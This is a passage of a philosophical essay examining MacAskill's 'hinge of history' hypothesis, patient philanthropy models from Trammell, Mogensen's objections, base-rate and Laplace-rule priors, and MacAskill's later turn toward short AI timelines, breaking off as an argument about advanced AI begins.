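Baumann distinguishes the stakes of an event from the stakes of an action. If a tornado may destroy someone's house and they can do nothing about it, a lot is at stake for them, but none of their choices matter. Baumann calculates event-stakes by multiplying the difference the event would make by its probability. If losing the house would be 100 units worse than keeping it, and the tornado has a one-in-five chance of hitting it, the event-stakes are 20 and the stakes of every action are 0.

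Another of Baumann's cases is a fork in the road. One road leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the traveller has no idea which is which. If heaven is worth 100 and hell is worth 0, each road has an expected value of 50, so the choice has stakes of 0. But the traveller's decision will make a difference of 100. A signpost would be worth 50, because it would raise the traveller's expected value from 50 to 100.

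Baumann also discusses a case from Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne in which someone must pick one of two envelopes. Both contain the same amount of money, either $1 or $1,000. The stakes are 0 here too, but telling the chooser the amount would not change that, because the choice has no effect on the result. Research would therefore be useless to the chooser, though it could help people at the fork, who lack knowledge.

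We can therefore calculate the stakes from either the chooser's own probabilities or all the facts. In the eleven-player game, if the later players' favourite numbers are fixed but nobody else knows them, the first player's stakes are 0 using the player's own probabilities and 100 using all the facts. Historians will often want the calculation that uses all the facts. Someone deciding what to do can use only their own probabilities, although a large gap between the two results is a reason to investigate before choosing. The stakes for MacAskill's hunter-gatherer, who could have shaped the whole future without knowing it, were high only when calculated from all the facts.

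An outsider may be able to do little about a choice even when its stakes are high. This problem came up in comments on two of Jacobs's posts. One example was a decision that rests with a single unknown person, whom a donor could find only at great expense, and the other was an asteroid that nobody can stop. If an effort makes the best action more likely and the worst action less likely by the same amount, the expected gain is that change in probability multiplied by the stakes. Shifting a choice with stakes of 1,000 by 0.1 percentage points gains 1, while shifting a choice with stakes of 10 by 30 percentage points gains 3. The good that a unit of resources can do must therefore be measured separately from the stakes.

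### The measures side by side

| Measure | Early and late choices on the same path | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable outcomes | Never larger later on a complete tree | A thousand outcomes may be equally good |
| Range of outcomes | Never wider later on a complete tree | All eleven choices have the same range when only the last one matters |
| Narrowing of the range | Either can narrow it more | It treats losing the worst outcome like losing the best, and misses early moves that settle the result when later moves are predictable |
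| Polarisation, measured by variance | Can rise along a path, but on average doesn't | The outlook may be polarised because of a tornado that nobody can stop |
| Distance between the outlook before and after | Either can be larger | It is zero for a decisive choice that everyone expected, and can be large when people only learn something |
| Stakes if later people choose well | Either can be higher, and a late choice often is if it is the last chance to correct a mistake | Small losses can add up when people keep choosing badly |
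| Stakes given how later people will really choose | Either can be higher | A wrong forecast of later choices gives the wrong stakes |
| Importance with all other decisions fixed, as Rewolinski and colleagues measure it | Order makes no difference | Later people may respond to what earlier people did |
| Gap between the best action and the default | Either can be larger | It is zero if people were going to choose correctly anyway |
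| Stakes of one person's part in a joint choice | Depends on who else takes part and what they do | Everyone's may be zero when the group's choice matters enormously |

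## Spending resources now or leaving them to later people

A donor who wants to do as much good as possible can spend money today or invest it for someone to spend later. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If returns stay one percentage point above economic growth, its share of the world economy also grows about sevenfold over that time. MacAskill, who gives these figures, adds that a delay of a few centuries loses only a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years. Someone who wants to spend now therefore needs a reason to think that money can do unusually much good now.

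Influentialness is the expected good that someone can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. If investing counted, earlier people would nearly always be at least as influential as later ones, because they could pass their money on with interest to whoever could use it best. MacAskill also counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment.

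### Pivotal times and influential times

MacAskill's hunter-gatherer didn't know what was possible, and so lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. People can lack influence because they have no unusually good opportunities or because they don't understand the ones they have. Later people could therefore have more influence than people today, even with worse opportunities, if their greater knowledge makes up for the difference.

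Influence here means the good someone could do, whether or not they do it. In MacAskill's example, a person in 1910 who knows what Hitler will do and could discourage him from entering politics counts as highly influential, even though they choose not to discourage him.

How much influence someone can have at a given time also depends on what kind of resources they have. Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist whose work MacAskill draws on, gave the example of the Cuban missile crisis in a podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020). The crisis was a pivotal time, but money probably couldn't have changed much because the outcome depended on a few world leaders. Trammell added that to steer events, people need them to be predictable as well as sensitive to what people do, since nobody could prevent a war that a butterfly's wings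 could start or stop.

Not everyone alive at an influential time is influential. A farmer in the Central African Republic may have none of the opportunities that a rich donor has, so MacAskill suggests measuring how influential a particular person is at a particular time.

### Trammell's model

In Trammell's basic model, as MacAskill describes it, the good a donor does at any time depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly extra spending loses its value, and a scale factor for the opportunities available then. The scale factor is influentialness. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, sets out the formula without a scale factor. With one added, the donor tries to maximise

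total good = sum over all times t of e^(−δt) × s(t) × u(x(t))

where x(t) is spending at time t, s(t) is the scale factor, and δ is the rate at which the donor discounts later results. The function u is x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the natural logarithm of x if γ is 1. A higher γ means that extra spending loses its value faster. The donor can't spend more than the fund and its returns allow.

If influentialness is constant, the donor should spend a fixed share α of the remaining fund each year:

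α = (rγ − r + δ)/γ

where r is the interest rate. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and a discount rate of 0.5 per cent, α is 0.5 per cent if γ is 1 and 2.75 per cent if γ is 2. If γ is 0.5, α comes out negative and there is no best plan. The donor can always do better by spending more slowly, but never spending anything is the worst plan of all.

If influentialness rises by 1 per cent a year, the effect is the same as lowering the discount rate by one percentage point. With a γ of 2, the donor should then spend 2.25 per cent a year instead of 2.75. So the prospect of more influential times is a reason to spend more slowly, but not always a reason to stop spending.

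Suppose a donor has 3 units to divide between now and a later time that will be twice as influential. If γ is 1, and we ignore interest and discounting, the best plan is to spend 1 unit now and 2 later. A small extra amount would then do equal good at either time, because spending twice as much later halves the value of adding more, which offsets the later time's doubled influence. Interest would increase the amount available later, but with a γ of 1 it wouldn't change how much the donor should save.

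### When the window may close

Each year there is some chance of extinction or of lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or power relations become fixed for a very long time. Either could make saved money useless. MacAskill includes this chance in δ rather than in influentialness, and the two-period example shows the effect of that choice.

| Chance that the window closes before the later time | Influentialness now | Influentialness later, if the window is still open | Best amount to spend now | Best amount to save |
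|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the donor should spend two thirds of the money now, even though the later time, if it comes, will still be twice as influential. The risk of losing a later opportunity can therefore favour spending now without making the present any more influential.

Whether to count the risk that the later time never comes as part of its influentialness is partly a matter of bookkeeping. The donor would also split the money evenly if the later time were certain to come but only half as influential as before. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, excludes changes in opportunities from the discount rate on the grounds that they affect how much good money can do, not how much future good is worth. A commenter replied that this is equally true of everything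 else in the rate except pure time preference, which means caring less about good simply because it comes later. That seems right. Someone who counted the risk as part of influentialness would give the later time in the last row a score of 0.5 and call the present more influential, but would still recommend the same spending.

Higher interest rates may compensate patient donors for some of the risk of extinction. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that if everyone knew there was a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, lenders should demand about one percentage point more interest. A patient donor would then be no worse off for waiting than if there were no such risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly find that extinction risk makes people more impatient. In their framework, having children can partly or fully offset the effect of a person's own risk of dying on impatience, but nothing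 similar offsets the effect of extinction risk. They conclude that a greater threat of extinction gives people less incentive to invest in avoiding it.

Lenders demand higher interest only for risks they know about. Trammell thinks interest rates didn't rise much during the Cuban missile crisis because people didn't know how dangerous it was. A donor who thinks the risk is higher than investors realise has a stronger case for spending now.

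The discussion so far has assumed that the donor can't affect the risk. *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction*, a summary of a master's thesis, models a donor whose spending reduces the chance of extinction. In this model, if the donor has little money, the best plan is to spend nothing until the fund has grown to a certain size. Waiting can therefore be right even when the donor's only aim is to prevent extinction and extinction could happen before the money is spent.

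### Leaving money to someone who may know more

A donor can decide whether to leave money to a later person in the same way as a planner decides whether to wait for information. Suppose the right use of a unit of money is worth 1 and the wrong use nothing. If the donor has a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly and the later person an 80 per cent chance, leaving the money is worth 0.2 more on average, so the donor should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 to do it.

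The later person may also have different options. Suppose the donor's best option is worth 1, and the later person's will be worth either 2 or 0.5. If both are equally likely, leaving the money is worth 1.25 on average, so the donor should leave it. If the chance of the better option is only 10 per cent, leaving it is worth 0.65, so the donor should spend it. The break-even chance is one in three. MacAskill describes this approach, "somewhat cold-heartedly", as treating later people as machines for turning resources into outcomes that are good by the donor's standards.

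These examples assume that the later person gets the same amount of money. At 5 per cent interest, one unit grows to about 1.55 in nine years, so leaving the money would do about as well as spending it now even in the 0.65 case, if there are no diminishing returns and no risk of losing the money. A donor may therefore do better by leaving money to someone less influential.

Parfit's claim that the next few centuries are pivotal gives little support to spending this year. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he would still favour investing if the next 400 years were all equally pivotal, because a donor who invested could spend far more in year 350. The case for spending now requires this year or decade to be much more influential than the ones soon after it.

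Money saved for later can also be seized by a government or diverted by trustees who abandon the original aims. Trammell put the chance of this at about half a per cent a year, based on what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions meant to last. That is small next to a 5 per cent return, but the figure is very tentative.

Doing good may also become more expensive as people get richer. Trammell argues that investment returns will usually outpace this increase because most people are impatient. Suppose the cost of improving someone's well-being by a given amount rises by 4 per cent a year, and people discount their own future well-being by 2 per cent a year. Interest rates will then be about 6 per cent, and a donor who values well-being equally in every year can do about 2 per cent more good for each year they wait.

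Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that poor people given $10 billion today could invest it themselves, so a donor who holds the money back is overriding their choice about when to use it. This fairly describes Trammell's argument, which gives more weight to people's later lives and to their descendants than those people do. Whether that is a good reason to hold money back depends on how far donors should defer to the people they are trying to help.

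### What other donors do

A patient donor may have reason to wait even if no later time is more influential. Trammell considers two donors who fund the same cause but discount the future at different rates. If they commit to their plans at the same time, the patient donor spends nothing until the impatient one's money has run out. With equal funds, a γ of 1, and discount rates of 3 and 0.5 per cent, the patient donor starts spending after about 65 years.

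If the impatient donor can commit first, they will spend faster, knowing that the patient donor will take over. In the same example, their money runs out after about 43 years. A version where both donors keep adjusting to each other has an equilibrium with the same result, though it also has many others. Even a small difference in patience can therefore lead to a complete division of labour.

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. On this view, it may be sensible for a fund to give nothing away for decades, although its founder has to trust that someone will eventually spend the money.

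### The argument from history

MacAskill also offers an inductive argument that later people will be more influential than people today. It has two premises:

- Influentialness has risen over time, mainly because knowledge and opportunities have grown.
- Knowledge and opportunities will continue to grow.

If both are true, today's donors should expect the people who inherit their money to be more influential than they are.

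To support the first premise, MacAskill compares people today with a well-educated European in 1600. That person didn't know about the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes and couldn't have done anything about it. They believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They also thought slavery was natural. This kind of moral error matters most to MacAskill because it would have led even a generous donor to the wrong causes. He allows that people in 1600 may have had one good opportunity, to shape long-lasting values through religion.

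The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear, because some people could already foresee dangers from new technology. Even so, scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and in 1970 people could do little about the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of people, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill doubts that donors would reliably have prioritized preventing extinction without it.

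He finds the same trend among donors who only want to help people alive at the time. In the 1920s, nobody could buy cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people. By the 1970s, donors could. Eradicating smallpox also turned out to be an extraordinary bargain, but he thinks donors could not have reliably identified such bargains in advance.

Howie Lempel, one of Trammell's interviewers, was less sure, because a thoughtful donor in the 1950s or 1960s might well have chosen to work on preventing nuclear war or eliminating smallpox. Trammell had already warned that it is easy to identify in hindsight who was working on the right things, but he agreed with Lempel that there were arguments on both sides. The record since 1950 seems too mixed to show a steady rise.

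The second premise is easier to accept. MacAskill lists many questions that later people may be able to answer, such as how likely civilisation is to recover from a disaster and how to weigh tiny chances of enormous gains. Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage and might make great progress. If so, later people will know better what to do with money, which is a problem for the view that the present is the most influential time.

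The case for waiting eventually weakens, because learning will slow down and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence. At some point, donors will do more good by spending than by waiting longer.

### What earlier people could have done, and what they would have done

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, points out that most of MacAskill's evidence compares the present with the past. Little of it shows whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, for example. The evidence may therefore show a recent jump in influence rather than a long trend.

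Another problem is whose beliefs count. Suppose a donor in 1600 can fund an observatory or a witch hunt. By today's standards, the observatory is worth 10 and the witch hunt −5, but the donor sincerely thinks the witch hunt is worth 20.

| Way of measuring the donor's influentialness | Result |
|---|---|
| The best the donor could do, by today's beliefs | 10 |
| The best the donor could do, by the donor's beliefs | 20 |
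| What the donor would choose, valued by today's beliefs | −5 |

MacAskill defines influentialness by what people can do, and he says that the probabilities in his definition are our own. The definition therefore gives a value of 10, regardless of the donor's ignorance and bad morals. But MacAskill's argument from history depends on ignorance and bad morals making a great deal of difference to influentialness.

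As a repair, Mogensen suggests asking how much good people would have done if they had tried to do as much as possible by spending directly. We use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and ours to judge the result. This gives −5 for the donor and a low score for the hunter-gatherer. The person who knew about Hitler still counts as influential, because they would have acted if they had been trying to do good. The repair seems to work, and Mogensen's more serious objections concern the distinction between spending and investing.

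### Where spending ends and investing begins

MacAskill counts devoting one's time to recruiting impartial altruists as investment. But his exception for religion suggests that making lasting changes to people's values is direct spending. Mogensen asks why the two should be classified differently. It is also unclear whether paying someone else to recruit altruists, or helping existing altruists gain influence, counts as investment or direct spending.

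The historical trend in influentialness depends on whether past actions count as investment or spending. Much of what people did in 1600 influenced the future by changing the knowledge, wealth and aims of later people. If all of that counts as investment, the influentialness of people in 1600 was low almost by definition. If it counts as spending, they may have been very influential, since they came earlier and could affect everything that has happened since.

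A natural definition of investment, using resources for the sake of the distant future, is too broad to help people who care mainly about the distant future decide whether to invest. It counts everything they do to improve the distant future, including preventing extinction, so by this definition they should always invest.

Trammell uses a narrower test for investment. He told Wiblin and colleagues that fundraising and movement building count if they turn resources now into more resources later, which people will then either spend on the cause or invest again. If new recruits will spend everything next year, the gains stop compounding. Research resembles investment in the special case where it makes all later work more effective by a constant percentage.

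This test avoids the problem with the natural definition, because preventing extinction doesn't give the donor more money to use later. It still leaves borderline cases, such as a university founded in 1600 that did some good at once and also trained people who did more later. There is no obvious way to say how much of the university's cost counts as spending.

### Comparing spending with investing

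Even with a clear line, a rise in influentialness may not be a reason to wait. Someone deciding what to do with money today has to compare the good they can do by spending it with the good they can do by investing it. Mogensen argues that what matters is the difference between the two at each time, but MacAskill's historical evidence concerns only spending.

Mogensen imagines that both have risen and have always been equal. The figures below show this case and a second one, in which investing starts ahead and falls behind.

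| | 1600 | 1920 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good from spending a unit | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Good from investing a unit, if the two stay equal | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Spending minus investing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good from investing a unit, if it rises more slowly | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Spending minus investing | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Influentialness rises tenfold in both cases. In the first, there has never been a reason to prefer investing to spending, and the increase doesn't provide one. In the second, investing used to be better, but spending is better now.

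Mogensen is right about which quantity matters, but these figures imply that savers expected to lose most of their money. If a unit could do 4 units of good in 1920, and investing a unit in 1600 was worth only 1 unit of good, then someone in 1600 must have expected no more than a quarter of a unit to reach 1920. Investing is better if savings grow on average, even after theft, war and changes of purpose, and later people can do more good with each unit.

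Diminishing returns can cancel the advantage of saving for a more influential time. The donor with 3 units was indifferent about when to spend an extra unit, even though the later time was twice as influential, because they had already set aside twice as much for it as for the present. Similarly, if enough other donors are saving for the same later time, one more donor may do just as much good by spending now.

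## How likely it is that the present is the most influential time

Leaving money to later people makes less sense if none of them will be able to do as much good with it as we can. MacAskill therefore examines the hypothesis that we are "among the very most influential people ever, out of a truly astronomical number" who will ever live. He suggests that "the very most influential" could mean the top million.

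Parfit never put a probability on the hypothesis that the present is the most influential time. MacAskill thinks Parfit would have agreed that we are among the most influential people if civilisation survives the next few centuries. If so, Parfit would have given the hypothesis more than a 10 per cent chance, unless he thought survival very unlikely.

Two views of history could support the claim that the present is the most influential time. In one, which MacAskill calls the Time of Perils, a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, people have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid it, and the danger will pass if they survive a few more centuries. In the other, a new technology will soon let some people lock in their values for the rest of history. The first view supports the claim only if the danger is temporary. If the risk of extinction stayed high forever,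 humanity could not expect a long future, and preventing extinction now would achieve much less. If the risk rose further, later generations might have the more important task.

### Reasoning as a random person

MacAskill's base-rate argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, before looking at any evidence about themselves, a person should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone who ever lives. For example, Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing else should put their chance of being one of the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

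The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. With only a billion people per century, that makes 10,000 trillion people. If people also settled 0.1 per cent of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, there would be a trillion trillion people. The chance of being among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. MacAskill also gives a more cautious figure. If only a hundred trillion people are yet to live, the chance is 1 in 100 million, about the same as winning the lottery.

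Such a low starting probability, or prior, calls for very strong evidence. The Bayes factor measures how much more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, and

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor.

Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 means raising the odds from about 1:100 million to 1:9. This takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, close to MacAskill's figure of 10 million. A randomised trial that barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The evidence for either picture of history consisted of informal arguments that few outside critics had examined closely, and MacAskill doubted that it deserved more weight than a well-run trial.

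### Cards in perfect order

Strong evidence can make a claim likely even if its prior is low. The chance that a shuffled pack of cards will be in any particular order is about 1 in 10^68, yet someone who deals them out and looks at them can be nearly certain of their order. The comparison with trials therefore proves less than it seems to, because looking at something can provide much stronger evidence than a trial.

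MacAskill also objects that the hypothesis is "fishy", meaning that some other explanation, not itself wildly improbable, would also lead us to expect what we see. For example, if a pack of cards comes out in perfect order, suit by suit from two to ace, probably nobody shuffled it. Even if the chance that nobody shuffled it was only one in a million, that is vastly more likely than getting the same order from a shuffled pack. If it seems to us that we live at the most influential time, the other explanation is that we are reasoning badly.

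Suppose that people living at the most influential time would certainly find persuasive arguments that they were, and that people at other times would have a 1 per cent chance of finding such arguments. Finding them would have a Bayes factor of only 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to about 1 in a million. For the result to be 1 in 10, people at other times would need to have only about a 1 in 11 million chance of finding such arguments. Someone who can check the arguments step by step may learn more than this, but only to the extent that their checking is reliable.

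In the third century BC, the Chinese minister Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival states, saying "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." Qin went on to unify China, so the moment was important. But MacAskill uses the line to illustrate that people see the importance of their own time much more easily than that of any other. He adds that people like himself and Parfit, who want the world to do more to prevent extinction, may be biased towards overstating the danger.

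### If this generation may be the last

The base-rate argument assumes a vast future population because MacAskill's hypothesis includes one. Mogensen objects that this is not what Parfit meant. Parfit thought we live at the hinge of history partly because humanity's survival is uncertain. If we knew that MacAskill's hypothesis was true, we would know that humanity would survive for a very long time, and preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

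An obvious repair is to say only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk of extinction soon. Mogensen shows that the base-rate argument doesn't survive this change. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If we knew that N was n, the prior for being in the top million would be 1/n. Since we don't know N, we have to average over its possible values:

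prior = sum over n of (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

Using 1/E(N) instead can give a very different answer. Suppose a party has either 10 guests or 1,000, with equal probability, and the host has one favourite. The expected number of guests is 505, and 1/505 is about 0.2 per cent. But a guest has a 10 per cent chance of being the favourite at the small party and a 0.1 per cent chance at the large one, which averages about 5 per cent, nearly all of it from the small party.

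Mogensen applies this to a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. The table is based on the assumption that a trillion trillion people will follow if it is not.

| Future | Probability | N, in millions | Chance of being in the top million | Contribution to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This generation is the last | 10% | 7,700 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 77,000 |
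| A trillion trillion people follow | 90% | 10^18 | 1 in 10^18 | about 1 in 10^18 |

The prior is therefore about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. Even if the chance of being the last generation were only 0.1 per cent, the prior would be about 1 in 7.7 million.

This greatly weakens the base-rate argument but doesn't eliminate it. Getting from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 still takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600. Almost all of the new prior comes from the case in which nobody lives after the people alive today, who then rank highly partly because there are so few others to compare them with. Whether they were really very influential in that case depends on whether they could have prevented the extinction.

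Mogensen argues that a donor needs to compare people today only with those who could still receive the money, which excludes people in the past. Counting past people might seem to strengthen MacAskill's argument, because at least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior for being among the million most influential people of all time is at most 1 in 100,000. But MacAskill already thinks that people today are more influential than any earlier generation.

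### The coincidence of being early

MacAskill may be able to recover the lower figure with a second principle, the self-indication assumption, which he accepts in a footnote. It says that a person should favour possible worlds in proportion to the number of people in them. A guest who reasoned this way would think the large party 100 times as likely as the small one. Their chance of being the favourite would then be 10/1,010 × 1/10 plus 1,000/1,010 × 1/1,000, which is exactly 1 in 505. In general, this assumption turns E(1/N) back into 1/E(N).

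But people also know roughly when they live. Suppose the guest knows that they were among the first ten to arrive. Any guest at the small party was certain to be in that group, while a guest at the large one had a 1 in 100 chance. This cancels the extra weight on the large party and makes the two parties equally likely again. The guest's chance of being the favourite is therefore at least 5 per cent, and it could be much higher if the host tends to prefer people who come early.

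Most of the improbability in MacAskill's lowest figure comes from being early. Suppose a trillion trillion people will live, and the million most influential are all alive now. A random person's chance of being one of them is the product of three smaller chances:

- 1 in 10 trillion for being among the first 100 billion people
- 1 in 13 for being alive now, given that they are among those 100 billion
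- 1 in 7,700 for being in the top million, given that they are alive now

Since we know we are alive now, anyone who expects a long future has to accept that we are extremely early, however unlikely that seemed beforehand. It remains uncertain whether influence is concentrated among early people, and a base rate can't settle that.

It may be suspicious that we appear to live so early in history. A commenter on MacAskill's 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, listed three possible explanations: we are very lucky; we are not really early, because the future is short or we live in a simulation; or early people do not have unusual influence. Only the third directly supports MacAskill's conclusion.

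The risk of extinction gives another reason to think that the present must be unusual if the future is long. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent per century, humanity would last about 1,000 centuries on average and would have almost no chance of lasting 10 million. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need an average risk of about 1 in 14 million per century. So someone who thinks the risk this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that humanity may well last 10 million centuries, must also think this century is far more dangerous than almost all the others.

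The base-rate argument, applied strictly, also casts doubt on the alternative of investing. MacAskill notes that someone who managed to invest for more than a thousand years might end up with a significant share of the world's wealth. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we were among the few people in history with that opportunity.

### A prior that favours early times

In the comments on the 2019 post, Toby Ord argued that the prior should favour early times. Some events that would make a century decisive, such as extinction or lock-in, rule out any later such event. Suppose that every century has the same chance of such an event if none has happened yet, and that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If n centuries have passed without one, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance for the next century at 1/(n + 2).

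*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers a slightly different assumption about the unknown chance, which gives 1 in 4,000. He would also measure history in lives instead of years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the two figures to 5 and 2.5 per cent. Ordinary evidence could then easily raise the probability above 10 per cent.

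MacAskill replied that Ord was answering a different question. A lock-in might be likely this century without anyone being able to affect it, in which case donors should save their money. He also showed that the rule gives strange results when used to estimate who will be the most influential person. If only three people ever live, the first has a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. These add up to only 3/4, although one of the three must be the most influential. By the same rule, the first person ever to live would have a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person in history, even if they knew that billions would follow. The results also depend on whether the count starts from the first humans, the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution.

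Ord answered that he wouldn't use Laplace's rule for "strongest" or other superlatives when the size of the population is fixed, but he thought it suited events that prevent their own recurrence. He also objected that MacAskill's approach proves too much, because it leaves almost no chance of extinction or lock-in over the next century. Ord conceded, however, that his own prior makes it surprising that nothing decisive has happened yet. By Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without such an event was 1 in 2,001.

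MacAskill and Ord ended up closer than their figures suggest. MacAskill accepted that earlier people deserve more weight, though not nearly as much as Ord gave them. The simplest reason to give them more weight is that they have more lives ahead of them to affect, but this can only about double a prior, for example from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 50 million. Ord's main claim was only that the prior should fall over time, and he acknowledged that this alone doesn't establish either his conclusion or MacAskill's.

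Another commenter averaged over several simple patterns that influence might follow, such as rising, falling or peaking once. After allowing for causes coming before their effects, they guessed that the most influential moment had a more than 50 per cent chance of being in the past and about a 2 per cent chance of falling in the next ten centuries. Thoughtful people's priors can range from one in a million trillion to 5 per cent, so the argument can't rest on the prior alone.

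### One planet, and growth that cannot last

MacAskill agrees that some facts about the present should raise the probability a good deal. Everyone still lives on a single planet, so one disaster can reach everybody. If people eventually settle other star systems, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation spread over many worlds. Civilisation is also tiny compared with what it could become, so a given sum of money is an unusually large share of all wealth. And people can communicate with almost anyone else almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest other star takes about four years, and one across the galaxy takes 100,000.

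MacAskill puts particular weight on the small size of civilisation. The danger of staying on one planet seems less important, because the annual chance of a collision with a large asteroid is about 1 in 100 million, and even a collision would probably not kill everyone. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the total risk of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six. He attributed nearly two thirds of that risk to AI with the wrong goals, and MacAskill thinks that a second planet would give little protection against such AI.

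MacAskill also thinks the single-planet period may be long, with people remaining mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years and mostly within the solar system for considerably longer. Even then, one group could influence everyone else fairly easily, because light takes about an hour to cross the width of the asteroid belt.

MacAskill finds the argument from growth more convincing. The world economy grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. Even at 2 per cent a year, in 10,000 years it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow down, which makes the present a brief and unusual period. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are more likely to reach one of them while they are inventing things quickly. MacAskill reasons that anyone who sees even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential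 time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls in the present 10,000-year period.

But 10,000 years is a hundred centuries, so if the 10 per cent is spread evenly over them, each gets 0.1 per cent. Rapid growth may also reduce the influence of people who care about the distant future. In a stable world where most people are impatient, they would neglect projects that take centuries to produce benefits, and patient donors could find bargains among them. When technology is changing fast, nobody can plan that far ahead.

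A donor doesn't need to compare the present with the whole of the future, since money may not last much longer than 1,000 years. MacAskill accepts this point from a commenter and considers the narrower claim that we are among the most influential people of the next 1,000 years. If 100 billion people live in that time, the prior probability of being among the most influential million is 1 in 100,000, and raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11,000. Including Mogensen's 10 per cent chance that this generation is the last raises the prior only to about 1 in 45,000.

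This is the strongest part of MacAskill's case. It doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, and the arguments from growth and from living on one planet do little to weaken it, because they apply about equally to the next few centuries. He concluded in 2022 that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but probably after us.

### MacAskill's change of view

In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill explained why he had moved away from this position. He described his earlier scepticism as an outside view, which means judging by how things usually go and expecting broad trends to continue. Taking an inside view means predicting what will happen from the particular causes involved. He had come to trust the inside view more, and he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years.

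One reason was the forecasting record. MacAskill had informally compared the two approaches since 2017 and thought that certain people who took the inside view had consistently been right. His examples were the spread of the coronavirus, the arrival of vaccines against it, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI as developers scaled it up. Some of these people had bet on their forecasts and earned far higher returns than the market.

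That record is fairly weak evidence against the 2022 chapter's premise that people have no reason to trust their own reasoning about such matters, the premise that made the hypothesis look fishy. MacAskill wished he had tested the forecasts more formally, and it is easy to remember the successes of people whose thinking one admires. Predicting a pandemic a few months ahead is also very different from judging how much this century matters compared with all later ones.

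MacAskill's other reason was the evidence about AI, which undermines the chapter's premise that only informal arguments, not data or trends, supported the case for a decisive present. By 2025, AI models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research. Researchers had documented rapid growth in the computing power used to train models and in the efficiency of their algorithms. Investment was rising so fast that AI was going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. MacAskill concluded that "the next five or 10 years really are a special time".

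The investment argument also helps with the main weakness of the growth argument, which is that it points to a period of thousands of years rather than to the present specifically. But the investment argument doesn't show that an extra unit of money or work can do unusual good during those years. Neither argument answers MacAskill's inductive argument that later people will be more influential because they will know more.

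MacAskill admitted that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, did not share many of his new views. That is a problem for an argument that relies on forecasting records. Superforecasters tend to take the outside view, so their disagreement may only repeat the original dispute. But their record is better documented than MacAskill's informal comparison.

The evidence about AI has become stronger since then. In 2025 MacAskill said the automation of AI research was in sight. Christiano (2026) expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI starts to automate that research, the way it has already automated mathematics. He is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, and he makes this forecast in a lecture series, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

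In February 2026 MacAskill told Wiblin that a handful of AI companies were deciding how a large part of the world's future workforce would behave, and that only a few people within those companies were making that choice. If so, those few may be extraordinarily influential even though most people alive today are not, and a donor would have to ask whether money can affect their decisions.

Some people now make such claims about much shorter periods than Parfit's few centuries. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in 2026 that how humanity acts over the next year will greatly affect the future. Wang is much better informed about AI than most people but, like Li Si, he is advising on events he is close to.

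## Advanced AI and decisions that cannot be reversed

People who think the next few years will decide the future usually base this on an argument about AI. It has five premises:

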